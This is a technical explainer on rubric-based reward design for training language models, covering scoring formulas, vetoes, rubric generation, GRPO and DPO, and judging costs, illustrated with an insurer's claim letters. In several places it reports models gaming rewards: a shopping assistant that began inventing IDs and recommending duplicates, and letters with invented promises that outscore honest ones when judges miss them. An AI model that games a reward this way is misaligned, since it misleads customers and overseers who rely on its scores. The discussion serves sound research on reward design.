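They tested general and prompt-specific rubrics separately on a shopping assistant, using Amazon's internal benchmark of 200 conversations. With rewards from program checks alone, the assistant scored 55.1 for overall helpfulness. General rubrics raised this to 58.7 and prompt-specific ones to 67.6. Using both gave 67.8, hardly an improvement. But the assistant trained only on prompt-specific rubrics had started to recommend duplicates and make up IDs, which barely affected its helpfulness score. Adding the general rubric largely stopped this.

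General criteria should do more for the insurer than they did for the shopping assistant, because all its letters have the same job.

### From verdicts to a number

The insurer settles on five general criteria. Four describe what it wants: the decision comes first (weight 3), the letter names the contract clause (3), it gives the appeal deadline (2), and it uses plain words (1). The fifth describes something it doesn't want, a claim that is not in the file (−3). A simple formula turns the judge's verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

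R = (sum of weights of desired criteria met + sum of absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

The absolute values of the weights add up to 12. Letter A lacks only the deadline, so it earns 3 + 3 + 1 for the desired criteria and 3 for inventing nothing, for a score of 10/12. The following paragraphs explain the other two scoring rules in the table.

| Letter | Desired criteria met | Invents a claim? | Weighted sum | With grouping | With veto |
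|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All but the deadline | No | 10/12 | 10/12 | 10/12 |
| B | Decision first, deadline | No | 8/12 | 8/12 | 8/12 |
| C | All four | Yes | 9/12 | 6/12 | 0 |
| D | Plain words | No | 4/12 | 1/12 | 4/12 |

Under the weighted sum, C scores higher than B. C might tell a customer that the insurer will pay for a hotel when nothing in the file supports this, whereas B is honest but omits the clause and uses some jargon. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for this problem, in which a response that fails a critical criterion can make up for the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

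The same paper describes a more common formula, which subtracts penalties, divides by the sum of the positive weights only and clips the result to between 0 and 1. It gives the four letters 7/9, 5/9, 6/9 and 1/9. The order and relative spacing are the same as before, so GRPO would train the model the same way with either set of scores. The relative spacing differs only when clipping changes a score. For example, a letter that invents a claim and meets no desired criterion except plain words would score −2/9 before clipping and 0 after, the same final score as a letter that invents a claim and meets no desired criteria.

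An undesired criterion can reward the wrong behavior if its wording doesn't match the sign of its weight. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which applies rubrics to questions about images, words each pitfall as something to avoid, so "met" always means that the response did well. If the insurer reworded its fifth criterion this way, as "contains no claim that is not in the file", but kept the weight at −3, it would penalize responses that stick to the file and so reward invention.

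### Penalties, groups and vetoes

The simplest way to put C below B is to increase the penalty for the invention. If the invention has a weight of −w, B earns 5 + w points and C earns 9, so B scores higher when w is greater than 4. A penalty greater than 9, the total of the desired weights, puts every truthful letter above every letter with an invention. The judge's other verdicts still rank the letters within each group. With the clipped formula, a penalty that large would give every letter with an invention 0.

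Another option is to group criteria so that a response earns their combined weight only if it meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this conjunctive grouping. In the table, the insurer has joined "decision first" and "nothing invented" into one item worth 6 points. C falls to 6/12, below B but still above D.

A veto is stricter. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by a 0 or 1 for each criterion that the response must not violate, so one violation reduces the reward to zero. It cites earlier work in which vetoes worked, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). C now scores 0 and ranks below D, a letter that tells the customer almost nothing. The insurer may well want this ranking, since a false promise can lead to a lawsuit, which is worse than the phone call that follows a useless letter.

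A veto makes the reward depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly finds an invention in letter A, A's score falls from 10/12 to 7/12 under the weighted sum, but to 0 under the veto. If all eight letters in a group contain an invention, which is quite possible early in training, all eight get 0 and the policy can't learn which was otherwise better. If the judge overlooks the invention in letter C, C scores 12/12 under all three rules.

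*Rubric Anchors* also uses saturation, which means that improvement on one criterion earns less and less beyond a certain level. This matters when a judge grades a criterion on a scale or counts something, but not for a yes-or-no criterion, whose score is already capped. If the insurer kept awarding more points for simpler sentences, a model could make up for a missing clause by simplifying its sentences further.

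### Where the weights come from

Most weights are guesses at how important each criterion is. Zhang and colleagues give critical criteria a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1, and Gunjal and colleagues have a model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or pitfall.

An early alternative was to fit the weights to data, as OpenAI did in *Rule-Based Rewards* (2024). Fitting takes responses whose order is known and finds weights that reproduce that order. If B is better than C, the penalty for invention must be greater than 4, given the insurer's other weights, and each further pair adds another inequality. But that ranking is also a preference label. To avoid asking people for such labels, the insurer could make pairs whose order is obvious, for example by deleting the clause from a finished letter.

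### One overall grade

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the response a single grade. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. The judge can then give C a low grade for its false promise, even though that criterion's weight is too low. Implicit aggregation also takes one call to the judge instead of five.

The drawback of an overall grade is that the judge decides anew each time how much each criterion counts. A grade of 6 out of 10 also doesn't show whether the clause was missing or the tone was wrong, so the insurer can't tell which criterion is causing trouble. If the rubric has one or two requirements that nothing should outweigh, a sum with a heavy penalty or a veto gives the insurer most of what it would want from an overall grade and still lets it inspect the verdict on each criterion.

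### Asking a model for a rubric

The easiest way to get a rubric without labels is to show a language model the prompt and ask for criteria. But such a rubric can make the judge less accurate than having no rubric. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric based on the prompt alone. When the rubric was based on the prompt and eight sample responses, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

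The 42.9% probably understates the rubrics' accuracy. Shen and colleagues count a preference only when one response scores strictly higher, so the frequent ties between yes-or-no totals presumably count as errors. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, give half credit for ties. In their tests, which used other models and nine evaluation sets, rubrics written from the prompt alone averaged 71.1%.

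A team can also have several models draft a rubric and then merge the drafts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only items that most of the drafts support. If a reference answer is available, the rubric writer checks that the answer meets every essential item, and treats any failure as a mistake in the rubric. This test is easy and sensible, but the insurer has no reference answers to run it on.

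### Splitting and filtering criteria

Shen and colleagues improve a draft rubric with a procedure called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD).

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four responses to the prompt, and a model drafts criteria after reading all eight.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, it is too broad, and the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favour responses from the small Llama3-8B over those from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely overlap with existing ones.
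4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

The average JudgeBench rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. More criteria make a total more reliable, but only if they provide different information. For m equally weighted criteria, Shen and colleagues show that the chance of preferring the wrong response is at most

exp(−m · μ² / (2σ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

where μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better response, σ is the noise in its verdicts and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. If ρ is 0.2, twenty criteria are worth about as much as four independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than five.

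RRD therefore reduces the weights of correlated criteria. It measures the correlations on unlabelled responses, collects them in a matrix Σ and sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2) · 1, where 1 is a vector of ones. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, the weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The correlated pair has a total weight of 1.5 instead of 2, so the method reduces double counting without removing it. Apart from this adjustment, it treats all criteria as equally important. Shen and colleagues recommend it for tasks where no criterion dominates, so it would be a poor choice for the insurer, which cares far more about invented promises than about plain words.

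With these weights, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3%, but it fell to 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote all of the sample responses.

Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train two small models on 4,000 everyday prompts. They report reward gains of up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama3.1-8B, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. These are gains in the score that training maximises, and each method's score comes from its own rubrics. The percentage also depends on the starting point. A rise from 0.25 to 0.65 is a 160% gain, while a reward that starts at 0.8 can't grow by more than 25%. When most responses meet a criterion, RRD replaces it with harder ones, so its reward would be expected to start low and grow by a large percentage.

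Scores on separate benchmarks give a better idea of the improvement, which was useful but much smaller than 160%. On BiGGen Bench, which covers a range of general tasks, Qwen3-4B rose from 77.9 to 82.8 and Llama3.1-8B from 67.0 to 71.1. When trained on simpler rubrics written with the same kind of sample responses, the models scored 79.2 and 66.9. On HealthBench-Hard, RRD raised their overall scores by 5.8 and 12.2 points.

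Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they tested RRD for improving a judge. They used equal weights, a different judge and half credit for ties, and accuracy averaged 71.6%, half a percentage point above rubrics written from the prompt alone. RRD improved accuracy on reasoning and mathematics but lowered it on safety from 86.1% to 76.4%. Part of the original gain may have come from breaking ties, and part from having two strong models write the samples.

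One published example shows how splitting can go wrong. A user asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The final rubric has 30 criteria and no word limit. The new criteria reward an analogy, a case study, industry statistics and details of technologies such as caching. No email could satisfy them all and still be short. The overlap filter and the stopping rule, which Shen and colleagues rely on to contain this risk, did not prevent the problem here.

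### Testing criteria on contrasting responses

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues add a criterion only if meeting it makes responses better. They reason from an idealised form of training, in which the policy meets the rubric completely while changing as little as possible from the starting model. Such a policy would write the same responses as the starting model, in the same relative proportions, except for those that fail the rubric. They can therefore judge a rubric before any training, by the quality of the starting model's responses that satisfy it.

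Suppose the insurer is considering the criterion "explains the decision in at least two paragraphs". The method needs two pairs of letters.

1. A model writes a letter that meets the current rubric and the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails the new criterion.
2. A model writes the best letter it can that meets the current rubric but fails the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it passes.

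Another model call compares the letters in each pair, and the criterion enters the rubric only if the letter that meets it wins both times. The first pair alone would be misleading, because cutting a two-paragraph explanation to one may remove half the reasons, so the shorter letter loses even if the number of paragraphs is irrelevant. In the second pair, the model was free to write a good one-paragraph explanation, and splitting it in two adds nothing, so the letters tie and the criterion is rejected.

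Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could spot a bad criterion by reading the rubric. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to pick the better version. On HealthBench rubrics, it was right 40% of the time when it compared the rubric texts and 91% when it compared responses written to satisfy each one. The test used models, but a committee at the insurer could easily make the same mistake, so it should read some letters that score full marks before approving a rubric.

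Across the nine evaluation sets, the method averaged 79.2%, against 71.1% for prompting alone and 76.0% for the best competing method. In training, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 27.8% to 47.1%, but much of this gain came from longer responses. After correcting for length, the win rate rose from 29.1% to 38.5%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from prompting alone. The stronger Qwen3-4B gained less, and its corrected win rate was only 1.8 points higher than with simple prompting.

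The method doesn't use reference answers, but it relies on the judgment of the model that compares the letters. Yang and colleagues warn that this model can misjudge responses it cannot verify, such as complex code. It may be equally unreliable at judging whether a clause supports a decision. Each prompt also needs its own rounds of writing and testing, which would add up quickly over thousands of claims.

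### Rewriting vague prompts

Some prompts are too open-ended for a complete rubric. Nobody can list everything that a good answer to "explain machine learning" should contain, for example. A model told to make the prompt more specific may add a reference to a guideline or document that doesn't exist, and the criteria then end up testing whether the policy refuses to answer. *QUBRIC* rewrites the prompt and the rubric together.

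Four strong models first answer the original question, and the method extracts key points from their answers. It picks one or two and builds a realistic scenario in which the model being trained has to reach them by reasoning. For example, "How does flood cover work?" might become a question about a cellar that filled with groundwater after a river had receded, under a contract that covers only surface water, with the answer limited to two or three sentences. A model then checks that the key points still answer the new question and that the scenario doesn't reveal them.

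A model writes the rubric by comparing a strong model's response with the policy's and turning what the policy left out into criteria. A final filter keeps only questions on which the policy's pass rate before training is between 20% and 50%, so that training includes both successes and failures.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 such questions. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics on the original questions lowered the score to 68.6, which is good evidence that rewriting the questions helped. The average on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, though each result comes from a single run. Strict instruction-following fell by 1.7 points.

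The insurer would gain little from the rewriting step, because a claim file is already a detailed scenario. It should still check the generated criteria for invented references. If a criterion demands a clause that the contract doesn't contain, every honest letter will fail it, and training can reward the model for making the clause up.

### Searching for evidence

A model that writes a rubric from memory can include only what it already knows. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, have a model search for information first. Over several rounds, it gathers facts, structural requirements and common mistakes, using earlier findings to choose later searches. It then turns this evidence into separate yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the plain average of the verdicts. A criterion may prohibit something, such as a particular false claim, but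 it has the same weight as the others. It would therefore be even harder to give a low reward to the letter that invents a hotel payment than under the insurer's own weights.

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to use search tools, on 1,000 examples with rubrics from different sources. Its score on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, rose from 69.9 to 73.7 with GPT-5's rubrics and to 73.2 with the criteria that came with the benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of science questions, its score rose from 50.8 to 57.3 with Gemini's rubrics and to 54.0 with GPT-5's. The best rubric writer seems to depend on the task.

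Rubric size mattered too. The most compact rubrics scored highest on expert reasoning, with 72.8 against 69.0 for the largest. On research tasks, the largest scored highest, with 50.6 against 48.7 for the most compact. Medium-sized rubrics scored only 45.4 on research tasks, so the evidence is weak for the steady improvement with size that Mei and colleagues describe on those tasks.

The policy can also take over the search and write its own rubrics for the next round of training. After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 73.8 to 78.0. When a larger model was trained for too many rounds, its research score fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and the fifth failed completely. The share of its rewards at or near 0 and 1 had already risen from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third, and Mei and colleagues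 use such a jump as a signal to stop.

### What the rubric writers still rely on

None of these methods requires human preference labels for the new task, but their other requirements differ. A stronger model's response counts as a reference answer if the method treats it as good.

| Method | Material for the rubric | Stronger model | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | The prompt | Usually | No |
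| Gunjal and colleagues, main method | A reference answer | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Eight sample responses | Yes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | In part, through the filter |
| Yang and colleagues | Contrasting responses written for the test | Yes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Responses from the policy and four strong models | Yes | Yes, from the strong models |
| Mei and colleagues | Search results | GPT-5 or Gemini, or the policy itself | No |

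The entry for Shen and colleagues is "in part" because their filter assumes that GPT-4o's responses are better than Llama3-8B's, which amounts to a preference label that no person wrote. They recommend turning off or replacing the filter where people may prefer caution or brevity, because a stronger model isn't necessarily better at either. Claim letters are one such case. Even the self-written rubrics of Mei and colleagues depend on a larger model, because the policy first learned to search by imitating 1,000 examples from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

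## How the scores change the model

Training uses the scores of the insurer's four letters to make the model more likely to write the higher-scoring ones and less likely to write the lower-scoring ones. The insurer can fine-tune the model on the best letter, pair the letters for direct preference optimization (DPO), or use GRPO, which trains on all four letters at once.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes all these methods in a common form. Each one computes the change to the model's weights that would make a response more likely, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a coefficient of zero means the response has no effect. The methods differ in where the responses come from and how the scores set the coefficients, so a wrong score harms training differently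 in each.

### Fine-tuning on the best letter

Best-of-n fine-tuning samples n responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the policy to imitate it. Under the weighted sum from the previous section, letters A, B, C and D score 10/12, 8/12, 9/12 and 4/12. Fine-tuning therefore trains the policy only on A, with a coefficient of 1.

Many of the judge's mistakes have no effect here because they don't change which letter wins. Wrongly scoring D above B is one example. A mistake that changes the winner is much worse. If the judge misses the invented hotel payment in C, C scores 12/12 and becomes the only letter the policy is trained to imitate. Sampling more letters makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose one letter in 20 contains an invention that the judge misses, and every such letter outscores the letters without one. A letter with an invention would then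 win in 34% of groups of eight and 96% of groups of 64.

The method also trains the model on the best of eight letters even when all eight are poor, so the insurer should set a minimum score. The method can still work well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on 606 science answers, each the best of six in an existing collection. Its score on ResearchQA rose from 64.5 to 69.4, matching a version trained by reinforcement learning on rubric grades. Reinforcement learning did better on the other three benchmarks.

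### Turning scores into pairs

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected response. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which here would give A over D. The loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(β · [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

where π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. The formula follows from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them. Solving for the reward r gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two rewards, and putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the formula above. The policy's own probabilities do the work of a reward model.

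At the start, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making A more likely relative to D than it was in the starting model. The training signal weakens as A's likelihood relative to D increases.

DPO uses the order of the scores but ignores the margin, so a six-point lead counts no more than a one-point lead, which may be noise. If the judge misses C's invention, the pair becomes C over D, and the policy learns to prefer a false promise to an honest letter that says almost nothing. The insurer could form all six possible pairs instead. If the insurer considers any letter with an invention worse than any honest letter, missing C's invention reverses the three pairs that include C and leaves the other three correct.

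Best-of-n fine-tuning and DPO usually train the model on letters it wrote before training began, although a team can repeat either method with new letters, as Yuan and colleagues did with DPO. GRPO samples letters from the current model throughout training. This can correct mistakes the model starts making during training, but it can also reinforce letters that score well because of errors the judge never made on the starting model's letters.

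### GRPO on the four letters

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the group mean as the estimate, which saves most of the computation and memory that the additional model requires.

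*OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. The calculation below divides the sum of the squared deviations by N − 1, where N is the number of letters. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by N. For four letters, dividing by N would make every advantage 15% larger without changing the proportions between them.

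The scores in twelfths are 10, 8, 9 and 4, with a mean of 7.75. The squared deviations add up to 20.75. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2.63, so A's advantage is 2.25 / 2.63, or +0.86. The table also shows the other scoring rules from the previous section.

| Scores used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, correct verdicts | +0.86 | +0.10 | +0.48 | −1.43 |
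| Weighted sum, invention missed | +0.44 | −0.15 | +1.02 | −1.32 |
| Grouped criteria, correct verdicts | +0.97 | +0.45 | −0.06 | −1.36 |
| Veto, correct verdicts | +1.01 | +0.56 | −1.24 | −0.34 |

In the first row, every verdict is correct, but the rubric's weights still lead training to reinforce the dishonest letter C more than the honest letter B. When the judge misses the invention in C, training reinforces C the most and starts to discourage B. B's score hasn't changed, but C's higher score has raised the group mean from 7.75 to 8.5. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a mistake about one letter affects the others.

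The veto gives the order the insurer wants, but if the judge misses the invention, the second row applies under every scoring rule.

GRPO applies a letter's advantage to every token in it. In the second row, the sentence promising a hotel gets the same +1.02 as the sentence naming the correct clause. The policy therefore cannot learn from the separate verdicts on the criteria which sentence gained or lost points. It can learn this only over many groups, as some sentences appear more often in high-scoring letters than in low-scoring ones.

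Clipping and the KL penalty limit how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has shifted by a set proportion, often 20%, in the direction the advantage favours. GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The rewards came from a reward model trained for mathematics, so these gains support the algorithm but are little evidence of how well rubric judges work.

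### When a group teaches nothing

Only differences between scores within a group affect the advantages. Adding two points to every letter's score leaves the deviations unchanged. Doubling every score doubles both the deviations and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

If all the scores are equal, every deviation is zero and the group provides no reason to prefer any letter. Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Bay and Yearick work out the general rule for answers that are simply right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, GRPO moves the policy towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones with a strength of

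√(k(G − k)) / G

If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the standard deviation of the scores in a group of eight is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.33 when only one is, and 0 when all or none are. Based on measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, an estimated 44% of groups of eight would teach the model nothing because all their scores would be the same. A weighted rubric allows more possible scores, so this should happen less often.

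GRPO can also strongly reinforce a judge's mistake when scores are nearly tied. Suppose three letters score 9/12 and a fourth scores 10/12 because the judge gave it the point for plain words. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.50, even if the judge gave that point by mistake. That is much more than A received, although A beat its group's mean by a larger margin.

A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this gives less weight to questions the model nearly always gets wrong, where a rare success could be especially useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 simple prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A third method, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups whose scores are all equal. If the insurer's judge is noisy, Dr. GRPO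 may be the safer choice, though with slower progress on difficult claims.

### Why easy criteria crowd out hard ones

A criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how much the letters differ on it. If the criteria are independent, one with weight w that a share p of letters meet contributes w² · p · (1 − p) to the variance of the scores. Suppose using plain words has a weight of 1 and half the letters do it, while giving the appeal deadline has a weight of 2 and one letter in 20 does it. Plain words then contributes 0.25 and the deadline 0.19, even though the deadline has twice the weight. In about two-thirds of groups of eight, no letter gives the deadline, so the policy learns nothing about it from those groups.

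A yes-or-no criterion stops affecting training once every letter meets it. On a graded scale, letters can still differ slightly in a quality that is already good, and a large fixed weight keeps training focused on that quality. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the weights during training.

1. The judge compares the responses in a group and scores each criterion from 0 to 10. The original weights turn these scores into rewards.
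2. For each criterion, the method averages the scores, counting responses with higher rewards more heavily. Dividing by 10 gives the criterion's saturation, P.
3. It multiplies each weight by roughly (1 − P)², rescales the weights to keep their total, and calculates the rewards again.

A criterion with a saturation of 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight before rescaling, while one with a saturation of 0.5 keeps 25%. The second calculation reuses the judge's scores, so it adds almost no computation.

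The researchers trained three models with a relative of GRPO and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Before training | Best fixed weights | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

Training on a rubric produced most of the improvement, and changing the weights added 1.4 to 2.5 points. *Focal Reward* reports beating the best fixed weights in all 18 comparisons, but each comparison uses the better of the method's two versions. With Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, one version scored 59.8, below the 60.2 for the best fixed weights.

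The gains appeared on the hard criteria, as intended. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria rose from 39.2% with fixed weights to 47.4%, while the rate on easy criteria hardly changed. Its responses were also about 20% shorter. Updating the weights throughout training seems essential, since weights that were adjusted at the start and then frozen did no better than the original ones.

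In the same experiments, models trained with a veto scored three to four points lower on average than models trained with uniform weights, which is a reason for the insurer to be careful with vetoes. The benchmarks don't measure false promises to customers, so a veto may still suit claim letters, but it may slow progress on everything else.

If the judge overlooks most invented claims, the criterion against inventing them will look almost fully satisfied. Focal Reward will then cut that criterion's weight, even though the insurer cares about it most.

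### Producing the missing examples

If none of the sampled letters shows a behaviour, no set of weights can reinforce it. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* therefore changes how the policy samples its responses. Before training, a model groups the criteria for science questions into six shared capabilities, such as explaining mechanisms and assessing evidence. Before each update, the policy writes four test responses to each question. Their grades are combined with earlier ones to identify the policy's weakest capability.

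If the test responses rarely do well on that capability, the policy writes four of its eight training responses with guidance. At each step, the guidance favours tokens that are more likely under a prompt describing the capability than under one giving neutral advice. The update still treats the guided responses as answers to the original question, with weights that correct for the altered sampling. Responses that are better on the weak capability also get extra credit, unless this would reverse a ranking on which the overall and capability scores agree.

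The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,460 science questions. Rubric-RL, the closest comparison, calculates a separate advantage for each criterion and averages the results, which already gives rare successes more influence than a weighted sum does.

| Training method | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA-Diamond | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 81.4 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| Best-of-six fine-tuning | 69.4 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 50.6 |
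| GRPO without rubric structure | 64.3 | 83.1 | 43.8 | 52.4 |
| Rubric-RL | 69.4 | 84.0 | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| Full method | 71.9 | 85.8 | 47.6 | 55.0 |

The full method scored highest on every benchmark. It beat Rubric-RL by about two points on three benchmarks but by only 0.08 on RubricHub, the source of the training questions. A different judge from the one used in training graded the open-ended answers.

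It is less clear why the method works. On 128 development questions, it scored 55.4 overall, compared with 54.3 for Rubric-RL. The score fell to 48.4 without guidance and to 48.5 without the extra credit, so each partial version did much worse than the simpler Rubric-RL. Yet in a separate check, guidance at its normal strength raised scores on the target capability by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a small improvement in the samples can hardly explain a seven-point difference after training. Variation between training runs may account for part of the difference.

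The method also requires 1.5 times as many test responses as training responses, and the judge has to grade them all. The insurer should probably try computing a separate advantage for each criterion first.

### What the judging costs

Suppose each training step uses 32 claims, with eight letters per claim and eight criteria. Grading every criterion separately takes 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 judge calls. Grading all the criteria for a letter together takes 256. OpenPipe's group ranking takes only 32, one for each claim. Separate calls reduce the risk that the judge's assessment of one criterion will affect its score on another, but each call has to include the letter again.

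GRPO also requires new grades each time training returns to a claim, because the policy has written new letters. Five passes through the archive therefore require five times as many grades as one round of best-of-eight fine-tuning.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the judge, Gemini-3-Flash, cost about $12 for 50 training steps. *Autorubric* is an open-source grading framework, unrelated to the similarly named method for image questions described earlier. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on 321 prompts that test whether a model follows complex instructions, and kept another 81 for validation. The prompts had an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Each step used 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, so 50 steps made about five passes through the training prompts. At the framework's default of one call per criterion, the judge made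 about 8,000 calls per dollar. Claim files and contracts would make the insurer's calls longer and more expensive.

The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698. Training was supposed to maximise this score, so the decline wasn't reward hacking. It also wasn't obvious from the policy's measured KL divergence from the starting model, which stayed below 0.003 throughout. The high learning rate may have contributed to the decline. It was 50 times the one in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, which trained a model of the same size with the same kind of small add-on weights.

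On the validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25. The researchers chose that checkpoint because it had the highest validation score of the ten they tested, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts were still not met.

When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the starting model and the step-25 checkpoint, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was not statistically significant. Rao and Callison-Burch call this check inconclusive. Both the judge and the responses had changed, so the check cannot show how much of the original gain depended on Gemini's preferences.

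## How well it works without labels

The gain in the *Autorubric* experiment shrank when a different judge measured it. Human comparisons of finished models are better evidence. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) collected some before rubrics became a common training method, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which tested whether preference labels from a language model could replace human ones.

### AI labels compared with human labels

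Lee and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts. One copy learned from human preference labels, as InstructGPT did. Another learned from the choices of the much larger PaLM 2 Large, which picked the better summary in each pair. The training steps were otherwise the same for both copies.

Human raters preferred the copy trained on AI labels to a supervised baseline in 71% of comparisons, and the copy trained on human labels in 73%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that the AI-label copy would win about 47.5% of direct comparisons between the two, and raters split them about evenly. For helpful conversation, the rates against the baseline were 63% with AI labels and 64% with human labels. For harmless conversation, raters judged 88% of the AI-label copy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label copy and 64% for the baseline.

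Both trained copies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. The extra length may have won them some votes, but they kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for it.

The study still relied on other human labels. Both copies started from a supervised baseline trained on human-written summaries, and the researchers used human preferences to compare prompts for the judge. Summarization also suits a language-model judge, because it can check the summary against the whole post for omissions. The insurer's judge would also have to interpret a contract, so the tie between the two methods on Reddit summaries may not hold for claim letters.

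### Vendors' results: TAO and RULER

When Databricks announced *TAO* in March 2025, it compared the method with fine-tuning on correct outputs. *TAO* samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and trains on the scores. The customer can add its own rules or judges to the scoring. Once the model is in use, its users' questions become prompts for another round. Only training requires the extra responses, so the tuned model costs no more to run than the original.

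The responses have to differ from one another. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, one of the method's developers, explains in MLOps Community's *Tricks to Fine Tuning* (2025) that similar responses get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. His team tried raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, but this didn't work particularly well. They now show the model its earlier responses when generating new ones, and check that the new ones are different enough. Ammanabrolu also advises against starting with a model that has already had a lot of preference training, because it tends to give nearly the same answer every time.

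Databricks compared *TAO* with ordinary fine-tuning on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It used three business tasks: answering questions about financial documents (FinanceBench, 7,200 training examples), turning questions into database queries (BIRD-SQL, 8,137), and an internal benchmark called DB Enterprise Arena (4,800). Ordinary fine-tuning used the inputs and outputs of these examples, while *TAO* used only the inputs. Databricks reports that *TAO* did better on all three tasks with both models.

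Neowin's *Databricks speeds up LLM fine tuning with better results* gives these scores for the larger model.

| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | FinanceBench | BIRD-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Without tuning | 82.7 | Not given |
| Fine-tuned on labelled examples | 81.1 | 54.9 |
| Tuned with *TAO* | 85.1 | 56.1 |

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 82.2 on FinanceBench, and GPT-4o scored 58.1 on BIRD-SQL.

The FinanceBench score without tuning is uncertain. VentureBeat's *The tao of data* says that *TAO* improved the larger model by 13.4 points on this task, which would put the untuned score at 71.7 instead of 82.7. *TAO*'s lead over fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples is more impressive if the lower score is right, because the labelled examples would then have added 9.4 points. If the untuned model scored 82.7, fine-tuning on those examples made it worse.

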